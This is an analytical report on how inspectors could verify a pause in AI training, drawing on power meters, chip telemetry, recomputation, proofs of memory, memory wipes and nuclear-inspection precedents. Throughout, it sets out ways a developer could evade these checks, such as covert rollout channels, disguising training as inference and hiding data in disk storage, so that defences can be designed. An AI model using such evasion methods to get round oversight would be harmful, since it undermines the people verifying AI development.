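Large-scale pre-training is relatively easy to distinguish from serving customers. The chips have to exchange gradients constantly, which sends around 400 gigabytes a second through the cables between server racks. A rack of 100 H100 equivalents that only serves text takes in perhaps 20 kilobytes a second. *Article VII*, part of a draft treaty on AI, would let inspectors limit the speed of the links between chips for this reason. A limit of 100 kilobytes a second per rack would be enough for the text, but sending one uncompressed gradient for a trillion-weight model, at 2 bytes per weight, would take about 230 days.

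Reinforcement learning looks much more like serving. Most of its computation goes into rollouts, whose traffic is text in both directions, so limits on the links between chips might hardly slow it.

Recomputation can detect some hidden RL training. RL changes the weights, so the updated model's rollouts should stop matching what the declared model would produce, and an exact replay would detect this sooner than a statistical check. But a match only shows which model wrote a text, not how the text is used afterwards, so a monitored data centre could still generate text for training somewhere else.

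Evaluations make the verifier's job harder. When a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities, the model attempts tasks and software scores the attempts, which is also what happens in RL. The developer would need to declare how many tests it runs, on which tasks, and where the results go.

A pause that also covered "internal inference", as OpenAI's did in September, would make verification easier. If a pause forbids all internal use, the verifier no longer has to distinguish tests from rollouts, and can ask why any output did not go to a customer. However, the developer cannot study its models during such a pause, and it may have paused in order to study them.

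### Whether to start with inference checks

The main reason to put these checks first is that taps and recomputation work with hardware developers already own, while chips with secure logs are years away. The checks also let a company keep its customers and revenue, which makes it more likely to agree to a pause. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that, with today's training methods, strict enough checks would give governments at least a year, which they could use to develop better security on the chips themselves.

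"Strict enough" is a demanding condition, though. The article's author would be confident of a substantial slowdown only if the verifier could do at least one of these things:

- account for more than 95% of the computing on the declared servers
- erase the servers' memory every few minutes
- reduce the covert channel in the outputs to less than 0.01%

The author knew of no prototype that reached any of the three and judged that the existing ones would probably be ineffective. In a later note in the same article, written after further discussions, the author expected that developers of such checks could make some of them work on short notice, and considered recomputation among the most promising. Cankaya's exact replay supports this, at least for public software and small models.

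Inference checks could give a false sense of security, because a developer could pass every one of them while training on undeclared chips. The checks also depend on training needing much more communication than inference, and researchers could develop training methods that need less. The article estimates that this would probably take at least a year, but does not apply that estimate to a world where AI systems do much of the research. That exception may already matter, since Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development.

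*Article VII* requires the owner to switch the chips off if inspectors decide that the available methods cannot provide enough assurance, and inspectors then keep checking that the chips stay off. Checking that chips are off is much easier than checking that they run only the declared models, but customers lose the service. A developer could also combine the two approaches. If 60,000 of the 100,000 chips are enough for the customers, the developer could switch off the other 40,000, and the verifier would only have to explain what the remaining 60,000 are doing. Matching outputs are not enough for that, because they show what the chips produced but not how much of their time it took.

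## Accounting for the spare capacity of declared chips

To find out how much of the declared chips' time was left over, the verifier can keep an account. Every declared chip supplies 24 chip-hours a day, and the verifier subtracts the hours it can explain:

$$U = C - V - I$$

Here $C$ is the capacity of the declared chips, $V$ is the time that verified work used, $I$ is the time for which the verifier has confirmed that chips were idle, and $U$ is the unexplained remainder. Each entry rests on a positive claim, for instance that certain replies took so many chip-hours or that certain chips were switched off. Because the total is fixed, a hidden run on these chips cannot have used more than $U$. (Chips that the developer never declared are not part of $C$.)

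Suppose the developer does switch off 40,000 of its 100,000 chips and serves customers with the rest. Demand falls at night, so customers occupy the running chips only 70% of the time. The verifier fills most of the gaps with test calculations. The account might then look like this:

| | Million chip-hours | Share of the fleet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity | 216.0 | 100% |
| Chips switched off | 86.4 | 40% |
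| Customer work | 90.7 | 42% |
| Test calculations | 28.1 | 13% |
| Unexplained | 10.8 | 5% |

Switching chips off leaves the verifier less to account for. It has to explain only about 92% of the running chips' time to get the unexplained remainder down to 5% of the fleet.

### What fits into the remainder

At 40% of their peak speed, the 100,000 chips could perform about $3.1 \times 10^{26}$ operations in 90 days. Five per cent of that is $1.6 \times 10^{25}$. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train GPT-4. So a verifier who accounts for 95% of the fleet's capacity could still miss a training run nearly as large as GPT-4's. One per cent of the capacity, or $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, is about ten times what was used to train GPT-3.

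These are upper limits, and how much the developer can use depends on how the remainder is distributed. If it is 5,000 whole chips, the developer can use them for a large pre-training run. Pre-training is much harder if the remainder is five minutes per hour on each of the 60,000 running chips, because every chip would have to load and clear the training state each time. Reinforcement learning could make better use of scattered minutes, since a serving chip already holds a model that can generate rollouts.

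Much smaller amounts are still useful. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* (2026) cites a project that trained specialised parts of a model, called experts, separately for about 10,000 H100-hours each and then merged them with good results. One per cent of the example fleet's time would be enough to train 216 such experts, and 0.01% would be enough to train two.

The article's figures also allow a rough estimate of how many rollouts the remainder could produce. Google's chips process about 6,000 tokens a second for every 100 H100 equivalents. (The article mistakenly gives 12 billion. Its own inputs, 480 trillion tokens a month on three million chips, give about 6,000.) At that rate, 1% of the example fleet's time is enough for nearly half a trillion tokens, or almost 50 million attempts at a task if each takes 10,000 tokens.

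### How small the remainder has to be

In his article, Joshua Clymer set three alternative conditions: less than 5% of the computing unexplained, memory wipes every few minutes, or a covert channel smaller than 0.01%.

The thresholds come from the way of cheating that worried Clymer most, in which the developer generates rollouts for reinforcement learning on its declared servers and updates the weights on undeclared chips. Each threshold blocks one of the three things the developer would need: computing time on the declared servers, a way to bring the updated weights in, and a way to get the rollouts out.

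The 5% limit on computing time reflects how many chips a developer might be able to hide. Intelligence agencies' past counts of covert military equipment, such as tanks and warheads, had a median error of 15%. Clymer thinks that chips are probably easier to count, but that a verifier could still overlook 5% of them. If secret work takes up less than 5% of the declared servers, it adds little to what the hidden chips could do anyway.

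Frequent wipes would stop the updated weights from arriving. Clymer assumed that the verifier would limit each rack to 100 kilobytes a second. At that rate, a small expert of 3 gigabytes would take about eight hours to upload, so a wipe every few minutes would erase it long before it was complete. To upload an expert within a minute, the developer would have to shrink it to about 5 megabytes, and Clymer knew of no near-frontier model that anyone had split into pieces that small.

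The limit on the covert channel depends on how many rollouts the developer can discard without hurting the model's performance. A model learns little from most rollouts, so the developer can discard many of them, but in one experiment that Clymer cites, performance began to fall when only one in 16 was kept. A channel of 0.01% would carry only one rollout in 10,000.

All three thresholds are based on what would slow training substantially. A pause on all training is a stricter goal, and a developer could satisfy the 5% rule while doing the GPT-4-sized run described above. A verifier who wants to rule out runs above 1% of the fleet's capacity needs a correspondingly smaller remainder.

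In the later note that singled out recomputation, Clymer also wrote that proof of memory would probably work and expected some prototypes within a few months. The note does not mention wipes, which the original text had called "maybe impractical".

### Timing the declared work

To estimate $V$, the verifier recomputes a random sample of the declared requests on the same type of chip and records the chip-hours and memory they use. It then scales the result up to all the recorded traffic.

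The remainder is a small difference between large numbers, so it is very sensitive to errors in this estimate. In the example, a 10% error in the customer work is about 9 million chip-hours, so the true remainder could be between 1.7 and 19.9 million chip-hours, or 0.8% and 9.2% of the fleet. To be sure that the remainder is below 5%, a verifier has to add the possible error to the estimated remainder.

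A developer can also make its declared work look slower than it is. If its private software serves customers in half the time the declared software needs, half of the declared hours are free for something else. Exact replay gives some protection, because faster software usually rounds differently and produces different bits. Services also often store the intermediate results for a long prompt that many customers share, and the verifier shouldn't count that computation again each time the service reuses the results.

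Even an accurate count of hours could miss a hidden job that runs alongside the declared model. A chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from its own memory, and its arithmetic units often run at less than half their peak speed. The hidden job could use some of this spare capacity. The verifier could ask the developer to fill this capacity with extra calculations, but getting close to full use this way might slow the service badly.

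Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, warns against relying on totals alone, because the number of operations used for training, or the share of computing used for inference, reveals little about what individual jobs did. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every pass through a model, with resource accounting as an additional defence against hidden work. This seems right for a pause too, since the total shows how much capacity was left for a hidden run only if the verifier has already checked what the declared jobs were.

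Engineers are starting to build parts of such a system. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware firm Amodo Design describes its pilot, which combines network taps and recomputation on a rack of Nvidia chips. The startup Lucid Computing is testing verification methods on H100 servers against a government-funded team that tries to defeat them and publishes both failures and successes.

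### Switched-off chips and proof of work

The simplest entry in the account is $I$. Inspectors can disconnect a rack from power, seal it and check later whether the seal is intact. But the developer needs to keep some chips switched on in reserve for the next busy hour, and those chips could be running any computation.

The verifier can fill that time with a proof of work, a calculation that takes a lot of computing to do and very little to check. If another job is using the same chip, the answer arrives late. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested several such calculations for use when the verifier trusts neither the chip nor the computer that controls it.

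One is a puzzle similar to those in cryptocurrency mining. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip searches for an input $x$ whose hash falls below a target:

$$H(x) < \text{target}$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the search takes $1/p$ attempts on average, while the verifier needs only one hash to check the answer. On an Nvidia T4, an older data-centre chip, the puzzles took longer to solve when a language model was running at the same time. A model that filled 9 gigabytes of memory slowed the search more than one that filled 2 gigabytes.

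Individual solving times vary widely by chance. The average time over $n$ puzzles has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the verifier needs about 1,600 puzzles for a 5% slowdown to equal two standard errors. Monfared and colleagues also tried calculations that a chip must do one step at a time, and the times for these varied much less.

Matrix multiplication is a better match for AI chips. It makes up over 90% of the arithmetic in large language models, and the chips have special circuits for it. The verifier sends a seed from which the chip generates two large matrices, $A$ and $B$, and asks for their product $P$. To check the answer without repeating the multiplication, the verifier picks a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones and tests whether

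$$A(Br) = Pr$$

apart from rounding. A wrong product passes one such test at most half the time, and Monfared and colleagues use five, which brings the chance down to at most 1 in 32. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the five tests take about 0.15% as much arithmetic as the multiplication.

A developer could send the calculation to another machine and continue training on the declared chip. If the other machine is an undeclared H100, the developer gains little, because that chip could have done the training itself. Special-purpose hardware is a more serious problem, because manufacturers sell chips that compute certain hashes far more efficiently than an H100 but cannot train models. Monfared and colleagues therefore use a hash function that needs a lot of fast memory. Matrix multiplication avoids the problem because hardware that is good at it is also good for training.

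The method's main drawback is that it wastes electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 28.1 million chip-hours of test calculations in the example would use about 20 gigawatt-hours. Monfared and colleagues also call their measurements heuristic indicators, not proofs, so a verifier could not yet enter the results in the account as they stand.

### Proof of memory

A hidden training run needs memory as well as time. In the common arrangement described earlier, training takes about 14 bytes per weight and inference takes 2. If the verifier can show that declared contents fill 95% of an H100's 80 gigabytes, the remaining 4 gigabytes are enough to train a model with fewer than 300 million weights on that chip. A larger model would have to be spread over many chips. The state of a trillion-weight model would occupy the spare memory of 3,500 chips, which would have to exchange gradients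 constantly.

A proof of memory works by challenge and response:

1. The developer declares what each chip's memory contains, such as model weights, and fills any free space with random-looking data that the verifier has specified.
2. At an unpredictable moment, the verifier sends a fresh random number and asks for a hash that combines it with the contents of randomly chosen blocks.
3. The answer has to arrive before a deadline that is too short for the developer to fetch the data from elsewhere or generate it again.
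4. The verifier computes the right answer from its own copy and compares.

Monfared and colleagues tested a version in which challenges arrive at random intervals of up to two minutes. Each memory access depends on the result of the previous one, so the chip cannot fetch the data in advance. If the developer has moved an amount $S$ of the data out of the chip's own memory, the answer is late by roughly

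$$\Delta T \approx \frac{S}{B}$$

where $B$ is the speed of the connection to the place where the data now is. An H100 can read from the rest of its server at about 64 gigabytes a second. Fetching 4 gigabytes that way takes around 60 milliseconds, which a verifier could notice even over a network.

Chips in the same server exchange data several times faster than that, and many of them hold identical copies of the declared model. A developer could keep one copy and send its contents to the other chips as they are challenged. Challenging all the chips at once or giving each chip its own filler data makes this harder.

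The number of blocks to test follows the same rule as the number of memory snapshots. Testing 59 blocks is usually enough to detect that something else has displaced 5% of the declared contents, but if it has displaced only 0.005%, the verifier needs to test about 60,000.

Customer traffic complicates the test because a model stores intermediate results for every conversation it is processing. These change constantly, so the verifier can't know them in advance. But it can demand a hash of the memory on the spot and later have the developer recompute the contents from the recorded prompts. Cankaya includes such memory challenges as an optional second source of evidence alongside the network taps.

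### From erasing gadgets to erasing racks

A memory wipe uses the same kind of challenge but also overwrites the declared model. The developer stops the service and fills all the memory with data the verifier chose, and the verifier tests random locations. The developer then reloads its models from an approved list. If the wipe was complete, no partly trained weights remain on the machine.

The idea comes from research on cheap internet-connected devices, whose owners want to remove malicious software without opening the devices. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, trace it to a 2010 protocol by Perito and Tsudik. The verifier sends as much random data as the device has memory, and the device returns a keyed hash of that data. The key is the last part of the data to arrive, so the device has to store everything else before it can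 start computing the hash.

Sending that much data is slow, so a 2011 protocol sent only a short seed, from which the device computed the contents of its memory. The computation grew with the square of the memory size. A 2014 protocol was much faster for large memories but guaranteed that the device erased only 1/32 of its memory. In 2024, Bursuc and colleagues published protocols that time the device's responses to limit the chance of cheating, even when the device can get outside help.

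Gil-Pons and colleagues compared seven protocols on three small microcontrollers connected to a laptop by Bluetooth. With the fastest hash function for each, erasing 2 to 8 kilobytes took between 1.3 and 31 seconds. The 2024 protocols used 71 timed exchanges to guarantee that 90% of 8 kilobytes had been erased, with a one-in-a-thousand chance that a cheat succeeds. Guaranteeing 99% would take hundreds of exchanges. An H100 has about ten million times as much memory as the largest area they erased.

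Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* applies the approach of Bursuc and colleagues to AI servers. The server computes a 32-byte label for each memory location from the location's number and the labels of certain earlier locations, called its parents:

$$L(n) = H\big(n \,\|\, L(p_1) \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, L(p_k)\big)$$

The bars mean that the server joins the values together before hashing them. A cheat who throws a label away to make room for something else has to recompute a long chain of others to get it back. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest number of hashes this takes and $q$ the number the cheat can compute before the deadline. The wipe is secure if

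$$q < \gamma$$

With a deadline of one millisecond and a processor that computes 40.9 million hashes a second, $q$ is 40,900, and Amodo set $\gamma$ to 65,536.

Only labels that take this long to recompute count, so the server has to calculate many more than it keeps. Treating 130 gibibytes of memory as a single structure would mean calculating more than 2,000 times as many labels as fit into it, which would take 61 hours. Amodo shortened this by dividing the memory into chunks and working on them in parallel. Scaling up measurements from H200s, newer versions of the H100 with more memory, gives an estimate of 43 minutes for one compute tray of a GB200, a later Nvidia system.

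That figure leaves out the disks. Amodo filled a one-terabyte drive with an advertised writing speed of 4,000 megabytes a second, but the speed fell sharply after about 12 gibibytes, and the whole job took about an hour and 35 minutes. Amodo extrapolated from this one drive that a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage would need over 24 hours. The estimate has become known as "24 hours for a rack", notably in discussions of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. But fifteen such drives writing at the same time would finish in about an hour and a half.

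Even a slow wipe would miss some storage. Amodo Design expects to leave less than one gibibyte of ordinary memory untouched, which is enough for an adapter or a very small model. Disks are a bigger problem because they contain spare storage that the computer normally cannot reach, and a developer able to reprogram a drive's controller could hide data there. On one reading of Amodo's estimates, this spare storage exceeds 100 terabytes in a full rack, enough for seven training checkpoints of a trillion-weight model.

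The most promising remedy is to keep disks out of the racks. The wipe would then take about 43 minutes, and the developer could reload its models quickly from a separate store of approved weights. Cutting the power might be faster, since most working memory loses its contents without electricity, although the data can linger for a while, especially if the chips are cold. The verifier could also stream random data into the racks over the fast cables that normally carry gradients. At 4 terabytes a second, enough data to fill 500 terabytes of storage would arrive in about two minutes, but disks could not write it that fast.

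None of this has yet produced a wipe that a developer could repeat every few minutes. A 43-minute wipe every four hours would take up 18% of the servers' time. Wipes at that interval would interrupt Clymer's eight-hour upload halfway, but a 100-megabyte adapter takes only 17 minutes to upload and could be in use for most of the time between wipes.

A single wipe at the end of the pause is much more realistic. Even if it took the whole fleet a full day, that would be about 1% of the 90 days. It could destroy the hidden copy of the frozen model before the developer could use it. The wipe has to cover every connected machine at once, or the developer could move the copy between them. The developer will also want to keep its customers' data and its own research files, and a checkpoint saved among them would survive.

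## Detecting training from power draw and chip telemetry

A hidden training run still uses electricity, even if the developer keeps no record of it. A verifier can measure power draw by clamping a meter to a supply cable, without trusting any chip or program that the developer controls. These meters can be added to existing data centres. Large training runs make a site's power draw rise and fall in a regular rhythm that customer traffic normally lacks, although power readings do not reveal which model is running.

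### A rhythm of about once a second

In synchronous training, the usual method for large models, thousands of chips work on each step together. They draw close to full power while they compute gradients. Then they exchange results, and the power draw falls by roughly 30% until the next step begins. Each cycle takes about a second.

A server that answers customers also works in steps, but it adds and removes requests at every step, so its power draw has no steady rhythm. Power draw also fluctuates independently across servers. If the power draw of $N$ chips rises and falls together, the total swing is $N$ times that of one chip, whereas independent fluctuations grow only with $\sqrt{N}$. With 1,000 chips, the total swing is 1,000 times that of one chip if they are synchronized and about 32 times if they are independent.

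If the hidden copy of the frozen model occupied 1,000 H100s at 700 watts each, the site's power draw would fall by about 200 kilowatts and recover roughly once a second. Swings from large training runs are big enough that grid operators already treat them as an engineering problem.

### Following the rhythm as it drifts

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a verifier could detect this rhythm from a site's power meter. Companies keep measurements of whole sites private, so the study simulated the power draw, using a model of training that Ko and Zhu had built to study the electricity grid. In each simulation, one main job took 90% of the peak power and eight small training and fine-tuning runs shared the rest. The main job was either training or serving customers, and the detector had to identify which from five minutes of readings.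 Because the small runs were always present, the test resembles monitoring a pause that permits some training.

The rhythm of a real training run drifts because each step finishes only when the slowest chip does, so one overheating chip or congested cable can slow the whole run for seconds to hours. A standard test that looks for a sharp peak at one frequency detected 98% of the runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23% when the rhythm drifted by about 0.4 cycles a second.

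Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a tracker, a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It divides the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each and measures how strongly the power oscillates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. Then it finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

$$V = \frac{1}{36}\, \max_{k_1,\dots,k_{36}} \left[\, \sum_{j} L_{k_j,\,j} \;-\; \lambda \sum_{j} |k_j - k_{j-1}| \,\right]$$

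Here $k_j$ is the frequency that the path occupies in frame $j$, and $L$ is the logarithm of the strength at that frequency relative to the typical strength in the same frame. The penalty $\lambda$ applies to every step up or down in frequency. Training produces a strong line that drifts slowly, so a path can follow it with little penalty. Serving produces strong spots at scattered frequencies, and a path that jumps between them loses much of its score to penalties.

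Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of the windows without a main training run exceeded it. At that threshold, the tracker detected every unconcealed run whose rhythm drifted by up to 0.4 cycles a second, and 96% of those with the largest drift they tested.

The meter can be fairly simple, but it has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. If it filters out fast changes before taking a reading, it needs about 3.4 readings a second. Averaging over a full second mixed the high and low phases, and detection fell to about a third, so a billing meter that records quarter-hour averages would be useless.

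The location of the meter matters more in the example. A run on 1,000 chips uses only 1% of the fleet's power. Kimpson and colleagues tested main runs that used between 20% and 90%, and they detected every run at 20%. One meter for every 5,000 chips, or 20 meters in all, would bring the hidden run up to that share, provided all its chips were behind the same meter. Nobody has tested a single meter for the whole site, but it might also work because the fluctuations of many independent servers partly cancel out, which the simulations did not account for.

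### What concealment costs

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated a developer who knows exactly how the detector works and tries to hide the rhythm. They tested eight approaches at 46 settings. In 43 of those settings, the detector still identified at least 95% of the five-minute windows. The strongest concealment hid 73% of windows.

That concealment did not slow the chips down, but the model learned less from the same amount of compute. In tests on a language model with 30 million weights, the developer needed 93% more compute to reach the same loss as without concealment. Tuning the training settings to suit the concealed run reduced this to 81%. A related approach, which hid 55% of windows, needed 267% more compute than training without concealment.

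The 93% penalty makes the account of spare capacity more useful. A concealed run that filled the unexplained 5% of the example fleet's time would achieve only as much as an open run of about $8 \times 10^{24}$ operations, instead of $1.6 \times 10^{25}$. But the size of the penalty is uncertain, because the frozen model in the example is more than 30,000 times larger than the one in the test.

### 260 false alarms in 90 days

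A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but it applies to every five-minute window. There are 288 windows in a day, so a developer that keeps its promise would set off about

$$288 \times 0.01 \approx 2.9$$

false alarms a day, or about 260 over the pause. Its chance of getting through a single day without one is less than 6%. With 20 meters, there would be more than 5,000 false alarms in 90 days.

Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the concealed runs. Combining the windows is better. If false alarms are independent, an honest site has more than eight in a day only about once a year, whereas a run that the tracker flags in just 10% of windows causes about 29 alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues tried a counting rule of this kind. Its drawback is that the verifier must decide in advance when to count, because checking after every window and stopping as soon as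 the count looks suspicious makes a false alarm much more likely.

Their main test allows the verifier to check at any time. The verifier compares each window's score with 5,000 scores from simulated sites without a main training run and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of those scores at least as high}}{5001}, \qquad e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

The detector starts with a total of 1 and, after every window, multiplies it by a factor $e$ that depends on the window's score. It raises the alarm if the total exceeds 1,000. The factor is about 0.7 for a score in the middle of the honest range, 5 for one in the top 1%, and 35 for one above all 5,000 honest scores. Two windows of the last kind at the start would bring the total to 1,225 and raise the alarm after ten minutes.

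The total behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets in every window that the site is training. If the site is not training, the bets are at best fair, so the chance of ever reaching 1,000 dollars is at most one in 1,000, however long the betting continues. If the site is training, high scores come up more often than the odds assume, and the money usually grows.

Among simulated day-long runs with the strongest concealment, this test caught 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within the day. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a main training run. A longer test would have caught almost none of the remaining 13%, because their scores were too low for the total to grow. The 87% is an average over randomly generated runs, and a developer who knows the detector could try to make its run resemble the ones the test missed.

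In these simulations the training began with the test, but a hidden run might begin on day 10. On an honest site the total typically shrinks by almost a fifth with each window. After ten honest days it would be so small that even an unconcealed run would need about 13 hours to set off the alarm, and a well-concealed one might not set it off before the pause ended. To limit this delay, the verifier could start a new test every day, but an honest developer would then face up to a 9% chance of a false alarm during the pause, unless the verifier also raised the alarm level from 1,000 to 90,000.

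### Innocent loads and irregular training

The tracker detects a regular rhythm, which work other than training can also have. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five non-training loads, including a power controller that cycles on and off, customer requests that arrive at regular intervals, and a non-AI program that repeats a similar cycle. Three decision rules more elaborate than the tracker alone each classed all five loads as training in at least 97% of cases. No analysis of power readings can distinguish two loads that draw power in exactly the same pattern.

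Evaluations could cause troublesome false alarms during a pause. A developer that runs them in large batches may have chips reading prompts in regular steps, which Kimpson and colleagues expect could look like training. The verifier could keep a list of the frequencies known to occur at each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their detectors, but it could then no longer treat a signal at those frequencies as suspicious. Recomputing the declared evaluations would probably be a better way to resolve such an alarm.

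The method also misses training whose steps are irregular or whose rhythm falls outside the searched range. Reinforcement learning is a particular concern, although none of the power or telemetry studies tested it. If a hidden run uses 900 of its 1,000 chips for rollouts, only the other 100 would probably show the training rhythm.

The simulated data is the biggest reason for caution. Ko and Zhu based their training model on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to build the serving model themselves and have not checked it against a real site. The threshold depends on that serving model. The day-long test also assumes that false alarms in different windows are independent. If equipment at a real site raised the scores slightly for weeks, the test would count each window as separate evidence of training.

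Batteries that smooth a site's power draw could also hide the rhythm of training, and a site may have them only to protect the grid. If a site has such batteries, the verifier has to put the meter between them and the chips, or on the batteries themselves, because they charge and discharge in time with the training.

### Measuring at the chip

A sensor on a single chip avoids the problem that a small training run is hard to spot in a large site's total power draw. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the supply cables of one H200 and measured the current about ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, then trained a classifier to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work. It was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its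 training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power draw when the chip updates the weights, because it is then mostly waiting for its memory.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training as inference, each with a classifier trained on only the other three. The classifiers detected at least 99% of the training under three disguises and 48% to 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule that checks for the brief drop raised detection under the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69% in the four models for which they report the slowdown.

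In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of a chip's built-in counters once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Reading them does not slow the chip or reveal the model or its data. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% for disguises that the classifier had not seen, designed by someone who had studied its previous version. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised runs that were spread over several chips.

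False alarms are a much bigger problem at this level. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the 30-second windows that contained no training. At that rate, one chip that did no training would cause about 88 false alarms a day, and the 60,000 chips still serving customers in the example would cause more than five million. The verifier can raise the threshold and look for groups of chips that show signs of training at the same time, since a large run needs many chips at once. It would still need a combined test for the fleet, like the one Kimpson and colleagues designed for a single site.

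A classifier may also fail when it meets an unfamiliar workload. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) took new recordings from the same type of chip and ran them through two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One labelled every window in which the chip was processing prompts as training. The other rarely made that mistake but completely missed one of the hidden training runs.

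Kimpson instead compares the chip's current only with recordings of declared work and flags anything that looks different, so the verifier does not have to guess what a hidden run would look like. On one H200, this check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When Kimpson ran it continuously and required three suspicious windows out of five before raising an alarm, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

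The check raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. Even at this rate, 60,000 chips would produce thousands of false alarms an hour. The check reacts to non-AI programs as strongly as to training, so an alarm shows only that the work was undeclared, which is enough for an account of spare capacity.

The check depends on the original recordings. If they leave out a type of declared work, the check usually raises constant alarms, which at least reveals the mistake. If the developer manages to train while the verifier is recording, the check can end up treating training as declared work and raise no alarm. Kimpson recommends that the verifier supervise the recordings and regularly test the check with known training that closely resembles declared work. The recordings must also cover several days, because in a rough test, a check built from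 a single session flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

### How much computing a power reading can rule out

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* is about what kind of work the chips are doing. A verifier might also want to know how much work they did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests estimating the chips' total computing from sensors such as power meters and checking that the declared work adds up to it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power measurements alone put only a weak limit on covert computing.

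The difficulty is that operations do not all cost the same energy. On an Nvidia A100, the cost ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules per operation, mainly because of the number format. The meter shows only the total

$$E = r_d C_d + r_h C_h + E_0$$

where $C_d$ and $C_h$ are the declared and hidden operations, $r_d$ and $r_h$ are their average energy costs, and $E_0$ is the energy for everything else, such as cooling. If the declared work could have cost anything between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ per operation, and $E_0$ is uncertain by $\Delta E_0$, the reading leaves room for

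$$C_h \le \frac{(r_{\max} - r_{\min})\,C_d + \Delta E_0}{r_h}$$

hidden operations. They must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

Even when the verifier knows the number format of the declared work, the upper limit on hidden computing is 1.16 times the machine's full capacity. The limit can exceed full capacity because the hidden work might use a faster format. This figure is deliberately pessimistic, but in a direct test, Kimpson and colleagues produced pairs of runs with matching energy use in which one run did extra work worth up to 41% of the machine's capacity.

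The limit falls to 5.9% under further conditions. The verifier has to rerun the declared work and know the chip's clock speed, which no available method can reliably establish from outside. It also has to assume that each hidden operation uses at least as much energy as those in two model components the researchers measured, and that the chip never went fully idle. For the example fleet, 5.9% is about 12.7 million chip-hours. The account of spare capacity already left a smaller remainder of 10.8 million, so the power reading would not reduce it further.

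### What each method has to trust

| Measurement | Source | Tested on | What the verifier has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rhythm of a site's power draw | Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated sites | The meter, and training-free readings typical of that site |
| Total energy | Kimpson and colleagues | A100 chips, measured singly | The meter, and that the declared work really ran |
| Supply current compared with examples of training | Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | The probe, and examples similar to the hidden run |
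| Supply current compared with declared work | Kimpson | One H200 | The probe, and clean recordings of all declared work |
| Nine counters on the chip | Rahman and Tajdari | Nine types of chip | The counters, the connection that carries the readings and the monitoring software |

The counters have the best experimental support, but during a pause they are the easiest for the developer to falsify, because the developer's own software reads them. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their result holds only if the hardware protects the counters, signs the readings and prevents the developer from replacing the monitoring program. Firmware snapshots need similar protections, and a verifier with those protections could examine the weights directly.

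A probe avoids this problem, but somebody has to fit it to the chip's cables and protect it from tampering. By the same sampling rule as for memory snapshots, probes on 300 randomly chosen chips would have a 95% chance of covering at least one chip from a 1,000-chip run. If the developer knew which chips had probes, it could run the training on other chips, so the verifier might have to fit identical sealed boxes to every server and leave most of them empty.

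Counters could be more useful on chips the developer rents. A cloud provider controls the software underneath its customers' programs, so a customer cannot simply send false readings. The verifier would then have to trust the provider, which may be easier if the provider has no stake in the developer's models.

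## Looking for chips and runs that were never declared

A developer could pass every check on its declared chips while training on others. If it kept another 1,000 H100s in a rented hall under a different company's name, no power meter, memory test or recomputed reply at the declared data centres would reveal them. A verifier therefore also has to look for undeclared chips, and for people and paperwork connected with a hidden run.

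### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

Until 1991, the IAEA mainly checked whether Iraq's declared nuclear material was where it should be, and as far as the inspectors could tell, it was. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, a site the inspectors visited regularly, in buildings they had no routine right to enter. They learned how far the programme had got only after Iraq lost the Gulf War.

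Baker (2023) found in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that inspections designed around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, in Iraq and elsewhere. Each weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement. Countries that accept it have to declare much more, including workshops that make parts for enrichment centrifuges and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at short notice and wipe surfaces for microscopic particles of uranium, which can reveal enrichment long after the equipment has gone.

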